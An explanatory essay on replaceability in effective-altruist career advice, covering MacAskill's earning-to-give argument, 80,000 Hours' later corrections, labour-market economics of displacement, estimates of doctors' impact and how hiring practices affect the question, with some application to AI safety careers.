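# Replaceability in effective-altruist career advice and its application to AI safety

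## The argument that someone else would do your job

Replaceability is the degree to which a job's results would have happened without the person who holds it. The usual example is a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. The surgeon's choice of career saves far fewer than 100 people, because plenty of qualified people want to be surgeons, and someone else in the job would have saved most of the same patients. The example appears in 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), a post that reviews the early years of the argument and partly revises it.

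Direct impact is the good or harm a person does through their job, which for the surgeon is 100 lives. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person takes a job and what would have happened otherwise. For the surgeon this number is smaller, but we can't tell from the example alone how much smaller.

In *Replaceability* (2012), Jeff Kaufman, blogging as jefftk, illustrates the argument with a hypothetical surgeon who does two life-saving operations a week, 45 weeks a year, from age 25 to 70, saving about 4,000 lives. If she retires at 47, her colleagues cover her shifts until the hospital hires someone, and other surgeons save the 2,000 or so people she would have operated on. If she would save 4,400 people over a full career and her replacement would save 4,000, her counterfactual impact is 400 lives. If she would save only 3,600, it is minus 400, although her direct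 impact is still in the thousands.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gives a much lower figure in *Making Your 80,000 Hours Count* (2026), an episode of the economics podcast EconTalk. He estimates that a doctor in the UK saves about one life for every ten years of work. That comes to four or five lives over a career as long as that of Kaufman's surgeon. The estimate is low because medical schools have a fixed number of places, so someone else would have trained instead. Rich countries also have so many doctors already that crucial operations would go ahead anyway, and the care an extra doctor adds is less urgent. Todd says the estimate could be off by an order of magnitude, and it describes a typical doctor, not a surgeon.

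The argument developed within effective altruism, a research field and practical movement whose members look for the best ways to do good and act on what they find. *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's introductory guide, gives a similar definition. Todd and the philosopher William MacAskill started 80,000 Hours in 2011, when they were about to graduate from Oxford and wondering what to do with their careers. The name is the number of working hours in a typical career. The organisation gives free career advice, and over 3,000 people have told it that this advice led them to move to higher-impact work.

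Since early 2025, 80,000 Hours has concentrated on AI. AI safety work is the attempt to prevent advanced AI from causing catastrophes, for example through systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. *AI safety technical research*, by 80,000 Hours, describes technical researchers as running experiments on current systems or doing mathematical work on future ones, at AI companies, universities and nonprofits. Other people work on policy, or recruit and train newcomers. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* counts a few dozen full-time workers in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025, while 80,000 Hours (2026) gives a figure of a few thousand people. One more person could make a real difference to a field this small, or almost none if every post has many equally able applicants.

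In its early years, 80,000 Hours leaned towards the view that you make little difference by taking most jobs that people think of as ethical. Its post *Just what is making a difference*, which it has since marked as out of date, opens with a car crash in which you push the paramedics aside and give your injured mother first aid yourself. You save her life, but she is left with permanent spinal damage, whereas the paramedics would have got her to a full recovery. The post then argues that jobs with a reputation for doing good attract many applicants, so whoever would have got the job instead is likely to be almost as good at it, and the difference you make by taking it is "almost zero". It allows an exception for people with particularly special talents.

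### MacAskill's case for earning to give

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) turned this into a philosophical argument about Sophie, a graduate with two job offers. She could work as a doctor for a charity in the developing world, earning an average of $50,000 a year. Or she could take a job that pays $150,000 on average, donate two thirds of it, and live on the same $50,000. The second plan is an example of earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate a large share of the income.

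As a charity doctor, Sophie would save ten lives a week. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she turns this one down, the charity will hire the next-best candidate, who would save nine. Sophie's counterfactual impact is therefore one life a week, compared with a direct impact of ten.

If Sophie refused the lucrative job, someone else would also take that one. But that person would probably keep nearly all of the money, so charities would not otherwise have had almost any of what Sophie gives. In MacAskill's view, taking the charity job only changes who works there, while earning to give pays for additional charity workers.

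He has three other arguments for the same conclusion:

- *Pay.* Sophie's $100,000 a year covers the salaries of two charity workers, one to stand in for her and one more.
- *Fungibility.* She can send money to the very best programmes, which in developing-world health achieve 60 times as much as the median programme with the same resources, whereas she can only take a job that somebody offers her.
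- *Uncertainty.* If she learns in 30 years' time that another cause matters more, she can redirect her donations much more easily than she could retrain.

MacAskill holds that the factors in these arguments multiply, and he offers what he considers a conservative guess at the result. If the charity job produces one unit of good, a typical graduate who earns to give can produce two by funding two charity workers. Each of them works for a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one the graduate would have joined, which raises the total to 20. Half of the good done in the charity job would have happened anyway, so the graduate would have added only half a unit by taking it. Twenty divided by a half is 40, so MacAskill concludes that the graduate would make 40 times as great a difference by earning to give.

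Replaceability accounts for only a factor of two in this comparison. If the charity would have found nobody else, earning to give still comes out 20 times better, rather than 40. With Sophie's own figures, in which nine tenths of the good would have happened anyway, the ratio rises to 200. The tenfold gap between charities contributes more, but it depends on the graduate being unable to get a job at one of the better charities. For a graduate who can, the ratio falls from 40 to four.

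MacAskill's calculation is also inconsistent. He subtracts what Sophie's replacement would have done from her work, but he credits the donor with the whole output of the two workers the donations pay for. Those two would presumably have done something else with their time, perhaps something useful. Subtracting that as well would lower the figure of 40, but the example doesn't include enough information to calculate by how much.

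MacAskill concludes that earning to give in a morally innocuous job is typically the better choice for someone who wants to do good, and he defends some morally controversial jobs on similar grounds. He does not argue that anyone has a duty to earn to give. Cholbi's *The Ethics of Choosing Careers and Jobs* uses replaceability to argue against such duties. In its example, a biochemist, Gina, can either do laboratory research that she would enjoy or lobby for the approval of a drug that could prolong the lives of hundreds of children a year. Cholbi thinks she may choose the laboratory as long as she contributes her fair share, partly because several of her classmates could do the lobbying successfully. On MacAskill's reasoning, the same fact would give Gina a reason to look for some good that nobody else was going to do.

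### Four premises

The argument needs three premises to reduce Sophie's impact from ten lives to one, and a fourth to support earning to give.

1. Someone else would fill the post if you turned it down.
2. The next-best candidate is nearly as good at the job as you are.
3. The displaced candidate would do little of value elsewhere. (The displaced candidate is the next-best candidate once you have accepted the job and they must do something else.)
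4. Nobody would replace your donations in the way that somebody would replace your work.

MacAskill supports the first premise by arguing that many people want charity jobs, so a charity will not be short of staff. This competition also gives some support to the second premise, since a large pool is more likely to include someone close to the top candidate. But he also assumes that the charity selects well, in which case Sophie got the offer because she was better, and the only question is by how much. His figure of nine lives a week is an illustration, introduced with "perhaps", and is not based on data about doctors or charities.

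The third premise, which the example leaves unstated, is that the doctor Sophie displaces saves nobody. That doctor, who would have saved nine lives a week in the job, is still a trained doctor who wanted to work for a charity, and may still save lives elsewhere. MacAskill concedes in a footnote that replacement can be considerably more complex than he describes. He leaves the complications aside because they do not affect his basic philosophical point, but they do affect the estimate of how many lives Sophie saves by taking the job. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, had already criticised the simple comparison because one replacement sets off a chain of others.

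The fourth premise contains two claims, which are not equally secure. The first is that the person who would otherwise take your well-paid job would not donate much. According to 80,000 Hours' *The replaceability effect*, the top fifth of spenders, which would include almost all bankers, give away about 0.4% of what they spend. If Sophie's replacement spent all $150,000 and gave at that rate, charities would get $600 a year from the replacement, compared with $100,000 from Sophie.

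The other claim is that no other donor would have given the same charity the same money. The replaceability entry on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, includes the question of whether someone else would have filled a charity's funding gap. If a large foundation would cover any shortfall, Sophie's $100,000 mostly saves the foundation $100,000. That may still do good, but her impact is then the value of whatever the foundation funds next. The problem is worse for fundraisers, because total giving stays at a roughly constant share of GDP. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* points out that the £1,000 a fundraiser brings in would therefore most likely have gone to another charity eventually. The fundraiser does good only if their own charity is more cost-effective than that one. So donations are less replaceable than work in Sophie's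 case, but this need not hold for every charity.

### A formula for counterfactual impact

The first three premises fit into one formula:

**impact = v1 − p(v2 − d) − a**

- v1 is the value of the work you would do in the job.
- v2 is the value of the work the next-best candidate would do in it.
- p is the chance that someone fills the post without you.
- d is what the displaced candidate achieves elsewhere.
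- a is the value of your own best alternative.

The formula is the total value produced if you take the job minus the total if you don't. If you take it, you contribute v1 and the other candidate contributes d elsewhere. If you don't, you contribute a. The other candidate then either gets the job, with probability p, and contributes v2, or carries on elsewhere while the post stays empty, with probability 1 − p, and contributes d. The difference is v1 + d − a − pv2 − (1 − p)d, which simplifies to v1 − a − pv2 + pd. The formula multiplies d by p because your decision changes what the other candidate does only if they would otherwise have got the job.

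In Sophie's case, v1 is 10, v2 is 9, p is 1 and d is 0. Ignoring the variable a for now, her impact is 10 − 1 × (9 − 0), or one life a week, the figure MacAskill gives. We can now relax the premises one at a time.

| What changes | v1 | v2 | p | d | Lives a week, before subtracting a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: MacAskill's example | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The post has an even chance of staying empty | 10 | 9 | 0.5 | 0 | 5.5 |
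| The next-best candidate is also weaker | 10 | 7 | 0.5 | 0 | 6.5 |
| The displaced candidate also does useful work elsewhere | 10 | 7 | 0.5 | 3 | 8 |

None of these changes looks extreme. A charity might well fail to fill a post half the time, a runner-up might be 30% less effective, and a doctor who misses out on one charity job might do some good in another. Together they raise Sophie's credit from a tenth of her direct impact to four fifths. The chance of an empty post has the largest effect on its own, and it also limits how much the other changes can matter. At p = 0, she gets credit for all ten lives however good the next-best candidate is.

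Counterfactual impact can also be negative or greater than direct impact. It is negative if the next-best candidate would have done the job better than you and would do nothing useful elsewhere, as with Kaufman's bad surgeon and the child who pushed the paramedics aside. It is greater than direct impact if the displaced candidate goes on to do more good than they would have done in the job. Suppose the nine-lives doctor loses the job to Sophie and finds work that saves 12 lives a week. Sophie's impact is then 10 − (9 − 12), or 13 lives a week.

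80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014) repeats MacAskill's labels "simple view", "simplistic replaceability" and "correct replaceability". Roughly, the simple view counts only v1. Simplistic replaceability is v1 − v2, as in Sophie's example. Correct replaceability counts everything that changes because of the decision. The formula only approximates this, partly because it represents the whole chain of replacement with the single term d, so d should be what the displaced candidate achieves after allowing for anyone *they* displace.

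The formula also treats filling a post as a yes-or-no matter, though often what matters is how soon someone does the work. Todd's example in the EconTalk interview is David Nalin, a doctor who found that people dehydrated by cholera and diarrhoea could drink water with the right concentration of salt, where doctors had relied on intravenous drips. Someone else would have discovered this eventually. But on Todd's account the treatment has cut child deaths by millions a year, so bringing it forward even slightly saved a great many lives. When p is 1, the formula gives a sensible answer for Nalin only if v2 is the value of the same discovery made later.

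That leaves a, which is the good Sophie's donations would do if her best alternative is earning to give. MacAskill guesses that they would pay for two workers, each ten times as effective as she would be at the charity. Since she would save ten lives a week there, her donations would save 200. She should therefore earn to give whether the charity job is worth one life a week or eight. The premises about replacement decide the question only when the alternative does about as much good as the job. A graduate with the same charity offer but more modest earning prospects might save five lives a week by donating. Taking the job would then leave the world four lives a week worse off than donating on MacAskill's figures for the job, but three lives a week better off on those in the last row of the table.

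## How 80,000 Hours revised the argument

80,000 Hours' early posts used replaceability mainly to steer readers away from popular ethical careers. *The Road Less Travelled* (2012) advised readers to look for work where they had a special edge, or that nobody would do without them. Its example was neglected tropical diseases, which got little attention because they rarely affect westerners and tend not to kill. Drug companies were giving the treatments away, and distributing them cost only 50p per person per year. The organisation recommended earning to give, which it then called professional philanthropy, on the same grounds.

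None of this implies that a charity worker achieves nothing. The post about paramedics went further by claiming "almost zero" impact, but 80,000 Hours had no data for this and simply assumed that the runner-up would be nearly as good. In March 2012, 80,000 Hours made a similar assumption about banking, where it said the choice between the top candidates was "probably pretty random". That post drew a more careful conclusion, saying that a banker in a harmful job still does some harm even if somebody else would have taken the job.

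### Kuhn's criticism and Todd's reply

In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, the blogger Ben Kuhn objected to how people used the argument to defend jobs in unethical industries. They claimed that an industry does the same damage whether or not you join it, because someone else will take the job if you don't. Kuhn gave three reasons to doubt this.

The first reason is bar hiring, which Kuhn calls threshold hiring. Many firms have no fixed number of posts and hire everyone who is good enough. His example is Jane Street, a trading firm popular with people who earn to give, which he says is expanding as fast as it can find capable people. If you join such a firm, you add to its staff rather than displace another applicant. Kuhn does not think Jane Street is unethical, and he admits that his evidence is anecdotal, drawn from his own experience in software and finance. The second reason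 is that ordinary firms respond to supply, so when more people want a certain kind of job, firms employ somewhat more of them. The third is that outsiders can't see how firms make hiring decisions, so it is nearly impossible to work out what would have happened without you.

Kuhn accepted counterfactual reasoning in general. He thought that replaceability might hold in particular cases, but that it depends on details people seldom know.

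Todd replied in the comments that people often misuse the idea, but that 80,000 Hours had never told anyone their net direct impact in a harmful career was zero. He said it had claimed only that counterfactual impact is typically smaller than direct impact. He guessed that labour-market effects multiply a person's impact by between 0.2 and 0.8, which is too small a reduction to treat the impact as negligible. His denial is fair to the March 2012 post on banking, but his account of what 80,000 Hours had claimed is hard to reconcile with the phrase "almost zero".

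Another commenter, signing as Paul, questioned how much bar hiring changes the argument. Paul argued that a firm has to set its bar somewhere, and that firms will slowly raise it as more people enter finance. Your arrival may then keep out someone who would have cleared the old bar, perhaps at a different firm, so you can be partly replaceable even if nobody is competing with you for a particular post. Aaron Tucker, a third commenter, applied Kuhn's point to charities, saying that if firms are struggling to find people to hire, good charities probably are too.

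### The 2015 post

In July 2015, 80,000 Hours published Todd's own correction, in which he identified two mistakes. The first is ignoring direct harm, as when someone takes a harmful job in order to donate and reasons that the harm doesn't count because another person would have done it. The second is ignoring direct impact, as when someone turns down a job at a high-impact nonprofit because another applicant would have done the work. In both cases, people treat an impact that is smaller than it looks as if it were zero. Todd wrote that if counterfactual impact is half of direct impact, half of a large benefit or harm is still large.

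He gave three reasons why we can't assume the reduction is large:

- The employer may be unable to hire anyone else at the same salary.
- The top candidate may be much better than the next one, and organisations often say that they find hiring very hard.
- The displaced candidate can go and work somewhere else that does good.

These correspond to p, v2 and d in the formula, and each casts doubt on one of the three premises that cut Sophie's impact from ten lives a week to one. Todd did not estimate any of them. He concluded that the importance of replaceability is highly uncertain, which is a weaker claim than saying it is small. Using replaceability to show that a job has little impact would require a much more detailed analysis, like the one 80,000 Hours had done for doctors.

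Todd kept the distinction between direct and counterfactual impact, which he thought most advice on ethical careers overlooked. He still argued that donations are harder to replace than work, but now called this a relatively weak argument for earning to give. He thought it mattered more that some people are unusually good at making money, that donors can switch to whichever cause is most pressing, and that good research exists on where money achieves the most. High-earning careers also often build career capital, meaning the skills, connections and reputation that help in later jobs.

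MacAskill also changed his position, and now thought that only a small proportion of people should earn to give. The blog of the Oxford Uehiro Centre, an ethics institute, reported his admission that promoting it so heavily had been "a marketing strategy". So within a few years the two founders had given up both the claim that direct work achieves almost nothing and the career recommendation that went with it.

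In the rest of his post, Todd apologised that 80,000 Hours had sometimes presented a misleadingly simple view in its early days, in which you compare yourself only with the person who would have got the job. It had also suggested that direct impact is typically near zero, and had used replaceability as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. He wrote that readers were not thinking about counterfactuals at all, but the full version of the argument was hard to explain, and the short version was sometimes more misleading than saying nothing. In hindsight, he thought it might have been better not to draw attention to the idea.

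He also regretted waiting so long to correct the argument after he knew that people were misusing it. He worried that it had put some readers off jobs at high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours itself. On its *Our mistakes* page, 80,000 Hours also says that it may have encouraged people to turn down jobs they should have accepted. Neither account estimates how many people this affected.

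Two weeks before Todd's post, Lila Rieber described in *The Bittersweetness of Replaceability* (2015) how the argument had affected her. She had planned to save lives as an infectious disease researcher, and reading about replaceability was "a gut punch". Research posts were highly competitive and she considered herself mediocre at laboratory work, so at best she would take a place from someone roughly as good. She became deeply depressed for a time while finishing a degree she no longer had a use for.

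By 2015 Rieber was doing a PhD in bioinformatics and had come to see a hopeful side to replaceability, because it implies that lots of people are already doing worthwhile things fairly well. She kept finding examples. While she was developing a method for filtering noise out of genetic data, another group published a far better one. She considered working for a science funder to move money into pandemic prevention, then noticed that the US government already spent $1 billion a year on biosecurity. Donating did not fully solve the problem either, because some of the charities she supported quickly met their funding targets.

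Rieber doesn't say where she first read the argument, and the career she gave up was in academic science, not at the kind of nonprofit Todd was worried about. The argument may also have been right in her case. She believed that she was no better than the other applicants, and Todd's correction helps someone in that position only if the people she displaced would have done something useful elsewhere. Advice to find work that suited her better would probably also have led her away from laboratory work, but without the conclusion that her efforts were futile.

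### The 2020 interview

Todd ended the 2015 post by saying he still wanted to explain how to analyse replaceability in typical decisions. He eventually did so in a podcast, *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020). Arden Koehler, a researcher at 80,000 Hours, asked him why someone at a nonprofit wouldn't be replaceable. Todd answered that in hiring rounds at organisations working on the problems 80,000 Hours prioritises, even the top couple of candidates sometimes differ a lot in how much they would achieve. He thought the best candidate might plausibly have twice the impact of the marginal one, in which case replaceability would at worst halve the best candidate's impact.

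The arithmetic is right, but it depends entirely on the factor of two. If the runner-up is 90% as good, as in Sophie's case, the worst outcome is a loss of nine tenths. Todd based the factor on his impression of hiring rounds, just as the 2012 posts relied on an impression that top candidates are nearly equal. Both impressions could be correct, since the early posts were about bankers and conventional charity jobs, and Todd was talking about small organisations with unusual needs.

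Todd also argued that two effects offset each other: you get credit for all of the job if nobody else could do it, and if somebody else could do it just as well, you free that person to do something else. Koehler objected that this fails when good jobs run out. If the world has only a hundred opportunities for great work and you take the last one, the displaced candidate has nowhere comparable to go. Todd agreed that this would make you more replaceable, but pointed out that the displaced candidate could still earn to give.

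For anyone who wanted to do the full calculation, Todd listed four things to estimate:

1. How much less an extra worker achieves than the average worker in the field.
2. How far an extra applicant increases the number of people employed.
3. How much more some people achieve than others on the same pay.
4. What the displaced people do instead.

He had kept rough notes on this for many years but had not got them ready to publish, and he hoped that hearing how complicated the issue was would discourage people from relying on the argument. A correction of around 50% seemed small to him compared with the other uncertainties in choosing a career, so 80,000 Hours did not emphasize replaceability when it helped people compare their options.

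80,000 Hours has published little on replaceability since. Its online archive has nine items under that topic, the newest of which is this interview, compared with 202 under career capital and 321 under personal fit.

### What the advice says now

In 2015 Todd suggested that readers could investigate the particular job, for instance by asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them. Or they could rely on easier questions: whether the job builds career capital, whether the organisation does high-impact work, and whether they have good personal fit. By then 80,000 Hours thought it had previously said too little about fit, and it credits the change mostly to conversations with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell.

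80,000 Hours' current career guide has chapters on career capital and personal fit but none on replaceability. *How to find the right career for you* defines personal fit as your chance of succeeding in a job compared with the average. It recommends reading about a field for a few hours and talking to people in it, then trying a project of one to four weeks, and only after that committing to an internship or further study. The organisation also sells the guide as a book, Todd's *80,000 Hours*, fully updated in 2026. A 2026 review on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, also titled *80,000 Hours*, quotes the same series of tests from the book, along with its advice that a trial job of a couple of months is ideal because you and the employer both want to find out quickly whether you fit.

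80,000 Hours still uses replaceability in its guide's chapter on doctors. *Can one person make a difference?* concludes that, because the number of medical students is fixed, a new doctor's impact comes mainly from being better at the job than whoever would have trained instead. MacAskill made the same calculation for Sophie, v1 − v2, which leaves out whatever the rejected student does instead. The calculation is safer for medicine than for most careers because someone else would almost certainly have taken the place.

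The guide has become more explicit about this. Fulcra's *Researchers largely agree that medicine has only increased average life expectancy*, a reader's copy of an older passage, mentions only that rich countries already have plenty of doctors. The current version adds, as a separate point, that the number of students is fixed. With every factor included, the guide estimates that an average UK doctor adds about 100 years of healthy life over a career, which it converts to three lives saved. Greg Lewis, the doctor who made the estimate, left clinical medicine because of it and went into biosecurity.

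In the guide, 80,000 Hours also estimates David Nalin's impact. It assumes that his treatment for dehydration has saved about 1.25 million lives a year and guesses that he brought it forward by five months, which gives him credit for roughly 500,000 of the more than 50 million lives saved.

80,000 Hours revised the substance of the argument but never withdrew it. It dropped the claim that most people make almost no difference in a sought-after job, and Todd came to believe that the next-best candidate is often much worse than the organisation had assumed. Much of the later advice still depends on replaceability. In its article on counterfactuals, 80,000 Hours recommends neglected problems because in a crowded field someone else would probably have done the same work soon. It also says that it can be worth taking a job you are no better at than your replacement, if that frees them for something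 else. In the 2020 interview, Todd said that personal fit already partly captures replaceability, since a person who fits a job well is more likely to be better than whoever would have taken it otherwise.

Personal fit is an imperfect substitute, however. The guide measures it against the average, but counterfactual impact depends on the next-best candidate, and someone far above average can be barely ahead of the runner-up. Asking the employer allows a better comparison, because it has seen the other applicants and knows whether it would leave the post empty. But an employer who wants you to accept has a reason to say you would be hard to replace.

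## Would the post be filled anyway?

In MacAskill's example p is 1, so another doctor is certain to take the charity job if Sophie turns it down. Asking the employer gives only part of the answer, because a charity may be sure it could hire somebody else, but if it hires that person away from a second charity, the second charity then has a vacancy. The effect on patients depends on whether Sophie's decision changes the total number of doctors doing this kind of work. Economists have a standard way of estimating that change.

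### How many jobs one extra worker adds

In a labour market, demand is the number of people employers want to hire at a given wage, and supply is the number of people willing to work at that wage. When wages fall, employers want more staff and fewer people want the work. The wage settles where the two numbers match.

Elasticity measures how strongly employers and workers react to wages. If a 1% fall in wages leads employers to hire 2% more people, the elasticity of demand is 2. If the same fall leads 3% of workers to leave, the elasticity of supply is 3. Economists call demand or supply elastic if it reacts a lot and inelastic if it reacts little.

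Now suppose that one more person joins a competitive market, meaning one with many employers and many workers of similar skill. Wages drop by a tiny fraction, x. If the market already has N workers, and D and S are the elasticities of demand and supply, two things happen:

- Employers create D × x × N new jobs.
- S × x × N of the existing workers leave for other work.

The number of new jobs has to equal the one person who arrived minus the people who left, so D × x × N = 1 − S × x × N. This means that x × N is 1 / (D + S), and therefore:

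**extra jobs = D / (D + S)**

The remainder is displacement, so p = S / (D + S).

In a market of 10,000 workers with a demand elasticity of 1 and a supply elasticity of 3, one new arrival lowers wages by 0.0025%. Employers respond by creating 0.25 of a job, and 0.75 of an existing worker leaves, so p is 0.75. If charity medicine worked like this, and the doctor who left would have saved nine lives a week and now saves none, Sophie's impact would be 10 − 0.75 × 9, or 3.25 lives a week instead of one.

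The person who leaves may not be the runner-up for Sophie's job. It could be a doctor at another charity who was already thinking of quitting and leaves when pay falls slightly. If we take p from the whole market, v2 and d must describe that doctor's work before and after leaving.

Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan, who wrote the 2014 analysis of replaceability for 80,000 Hours at the request of MacAskill and Todd, treats the fraction of a job that each extra worker creates as an average. One extra worker changes wages too little for most firms to revise their plans. But if 1,000 extra workers would lead firms to create 250 jobs, some of those workers must cause a firm to hire, and you can't know in advance whether you will be one of them. Your expected effect is therefore a thousandth of the total, or a quarter of a job.

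The ratio is always between 0 and 1. It is 0.5 when labor supply and demand are equally elastic, and lower when workers can leave more easily than employers can create jobs. Kuhn used the same ratio to criticize replaceability, and Todd's guess in reply, that an extra worker adds between 0.2 and 0.8 of a job, is an estimate of it.

### Estimates for different kinds of work

O'Keeffe-O'Donovan's main conclusion was that no single number fits every career. The analysis gives tentative estimates for four kinds of work.

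| Kind of work | Extra jobs per new worker | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Professions with a cap on licences or training places | About 0 | More applicants do not produce more places |
| Banking and consultancy | Under 0.5 | Workers have transferable skills and move elsewhere when pay falls |
| Charities | Perhaps 0.5 to 1 | Workers care about the sector and stay when pay falls |
| Very specialised employers, such as GiveWell | Close to 1 | The employer cannot find enough suitable people |

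These come from reasoning about how each market works, not from measured elasticities, which mostly don't exist for single industries. Measuring how employers react to wages requires an event that changes only the supply of workers, and such events are rare. Estimates for the whole economy are little help, because leaving work altogether is a much bigger step than moving from one industry to another.

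Studies of the same narrow market sometimes disagree widely. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan cites one estimate that puts the elasticity of the supply of nurses to an individual hospital between 1.3 and 3.8, and a later one that puts it at 0.1. If the elasticity of demand is 1, an extra nurse adds 0.2 of a job when the supply elasticity is 3.8 and 0.9 of a job when it is 0.1. A nurse could therefore be mostly replaceable or hardly replaceable, depending on which study is right.

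O'Keeffe-O'Donovan's estimate for charities is the most relevant to Sophie, and it contradicts MacAskill. Both start from the fact that many people are keen to work for charities. MacAskill infers that a charity will never be short of staff, so p is 1, but O'Keeffe-O'Donovan infers that charity workers won't leave over a small drop in pay, so a newcomer displaces fewer of them and p is below a half.

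They disagree because O'Keeffe-O'Donovan assumes that pay adjusts. If a charity can pay slightly less when more people want to work for it, the same budget covers more staff. But if it has a fixed pay scale and a queue of qualified applicants, one more applicant only makes the queue longer. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan describes the same problem in Asian garment factories, where a minimum wage keeps pay above the level at which everyone who wants a job could get one, so an extra worker adds no jobs. MacAskill is therefore right about a charity that turns away good applicants and won't lower its salaries, and probably wrong about one that pays less so it can hire more of them.

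### The study of doctors

80,000 Hours' most detailed attempt to quantify this is its study of British doctors, which began as a series of posts in 2012. *How many lives does a doctor save?* (Lewis, 2015) collects the original version. Lewis divided an estimate of medicine's total benefit to health in the UK by the number of doctors, and got about 2,600 years of healthy life per medical career, or roughly 90 lives.

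That figure is an average, and an extra doctor does less. Lewis used three international comparisons of health and numbers of doctors to estimate how many years one more doctor would add. The comparisons gave 950, 670 and 645 years, and he settled on 760.

In the part on replacement, Todd assumed a demand elasticity of 0.5 and a supply elasticity of 0.75, and concluded that one more person willing to be a doctor adds 0.6 of a doctor. This looks like a slip, because those elasticities give 0.5 / 1.25, or 0.4, and 0.6 is the share of a doctor who gets displaced. The benefit of a medical career at this stage of the calculation should therefore have been about 300 years of healthy life, not 450.

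The slip has less effect on Todd's final figure. He assumed that the National Health Service would lose some of its weakest doctors, who achieve about 55% as much as an average one. On his numbers, an average recruit adds the equivalent of 0.8 of a doctor, or 600 years. With the correct ratio, the result is 0.67 of a doctor, or about 510 years. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan reviewed the figure of 0.6 and found it very reasonable, because the supply of and demand for doctors both seemed fairly inelastic and equal elasticities would give 0.5. The same reasoning supports 0.4 equally well, since it is just as close to 0.5.

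A larger problem is that the ratio describes a market in which pay and numbers can adjust, but British medical schools have a fixed number of places. Todd acknowledged that the market was probably not in equilibrium but could not say how this affected his figure. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan addressed the problem by separating the decision to apply to medical school from a qualified doctor's decision to stay in medicine. Because places are fixed, a student who applies adds no doctors. But O'Keeffe-O'Donovan's impression was that the UK had gradually phased out its controls on the pay and numbers of qualified doctors, so a doctor who decides to stay does add to the total, by an amount that depends on the two elasticities.

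Lewis made the same distinction when he updated the study in 2023, and his figures came out much lower. 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 1)* puts the average at 2,100 years of healthy life per career, which he converts to 70 lives by counting 30 years as one life. The sequel, 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 2)*, reduces this in several steps:

1. Countries with more doctors are healthier, but the benefit levels off well below the number the UK already has. Going from 300 to 301 doctors per 100,000 people adds about five years of healthy life a year, or 200 over a career. That is about seven lives.
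2. Countries with more doctors are also richer, and wealth improves health in other ways. Allowing for wealth, education and similar factors halves the estimate to 100 years, the figure in 80,000 Hours' career guide. The remaining link between doctors and health is not statistically significant.
3. Nurses, laboratory staff and others deserve some of the credit, so Lewis would divide by at least two.
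4. Another applicant would have taken the place at medical school, so he would divide by at least two again.

Halving the figure twice would leave 25 years, slightly less than one life. Lewis rounds this up to about one year of healthy life for each year of work, which comes to one or two lives per career.

Replacement by another applicant explains only one of these reductions, and Lewis doesn't think the replacement is complete. A larger pool of applicants lets medical schools be choosier, so an additional applicant may still slightly improve the quality of doctors. The tenfold drop in the first step comes from doctors adjusting their work when a colleague leaves. Lewis writes that when he left clinical practice there was no "Greg-shaped hole" in the health service, because his colleagues took over his most important work and dropped the least important parts of their own.

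This limits how much impact you gain by taking a post that would otherwise stay empty. Even if nobody would replace Sophie (p = 0), she gets credit for all ten lives a week only if all ten would be lost without her. If the charity's other doctors would have treated her most urgent patients, v1 is less than ten.

US medicine shows how little a capped profession responds to demand for places. *Physician Competition* (Gottlieb and Nicholson, 2026) reports that traditional US medical schools had 2.3 applicants for every place in 2025, and that the ratio has been above two every year since 2003. Between 1980 and 2025 the number of places grew by 34%, while the population grew by 50%. The caps change in response to official forecasts rather than the number of applicants. In 1981 a government committee predicted a surplus of 145,000 doctors, Congress ended its subsidies to medical schools, and the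 number of graduates hardly changed until the mid-2000s. By then forecasts predicted a shortage, and the schools began to expand.

The US also limits the number of hospital training posts, which doctors need after medical school. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan's point that a qualified doctor adds to the total number of doctors is therefore weaker for new graduates there. If one of them gives up a training post, a graduate of a foreign medical school may take it.

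### Slot hiring and bar hiring

The market model describes thousands of employers at once, so someone considering a small nonprofit can learn more from how that organisation decides whom to hire.

Under slot hiring, an employer decides how many posts it has and fills them with the best candidates available. Suppose it has five posts and you are the third-best applicant. If you decline, the sixth-best gets an offer. The employer ends up with five people either way, so p is close to 1 unless it runs out of acceptable applicants. Most employers work like this, including government departments with fixed posts.

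Under bar hiring, the method Kuhn described at Jane Street, an employer makes an offer to every applicant who meets a set standard. If eight applicants meet it, all eight get offers. If you decline yours, the employer hires seven people rather than take someone below the standard, so p is close to 0. In the market model, this employer's demand for good staff is extremely elastic, so D / (D + S) is close to 1.

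Whether an organisation should fix the number of hires in advance depends mainly on how quickly the value of another hire falls. A charity badly needs one head of finance and has little use for a second, so it should advertise one post. A research group with a long list of important questions might get nearly as much from its tenth researcher as from its ninth, so it does better not to fix a number.

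If applicants are closely matched, the employer can choose a sensible number of hires before seeing them, but if a few are excellent and the rest are poor, it does better to wait and see how many excellent ones turn up. Bar hiring also requires trust, because a director can easily check that a manager hired three people but not that all three were good enough, and some managers would like a bigger team than they need. When the director and the managers agree on the standard, they can use it all year and hire a strong candidate who turns up between hiring rounds.

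Displacement returns, however, if an organisation moves its bar to match the number of people it can supervise. Suppose it has four managers, who can each supervise five new people. If 18 applicants clear the bar, all of them join, and each adds one person to the staff. If 25 clear it, the organisation raises the bar until only 20 get through. If one of those 20 then withdraws, it can lower the bar slightly to admit the next person. The organisation still says that it hires everyone who is good enough, but p has gone from 0 to 1.

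The same thing happens if the organisation runs out of money or desks. In AI safety, the limit has often been a shortage of senior people to supervise newcomers. An applicant who can manage others has the opposite effect, because each extra manager in this example makes room for five more recruits.

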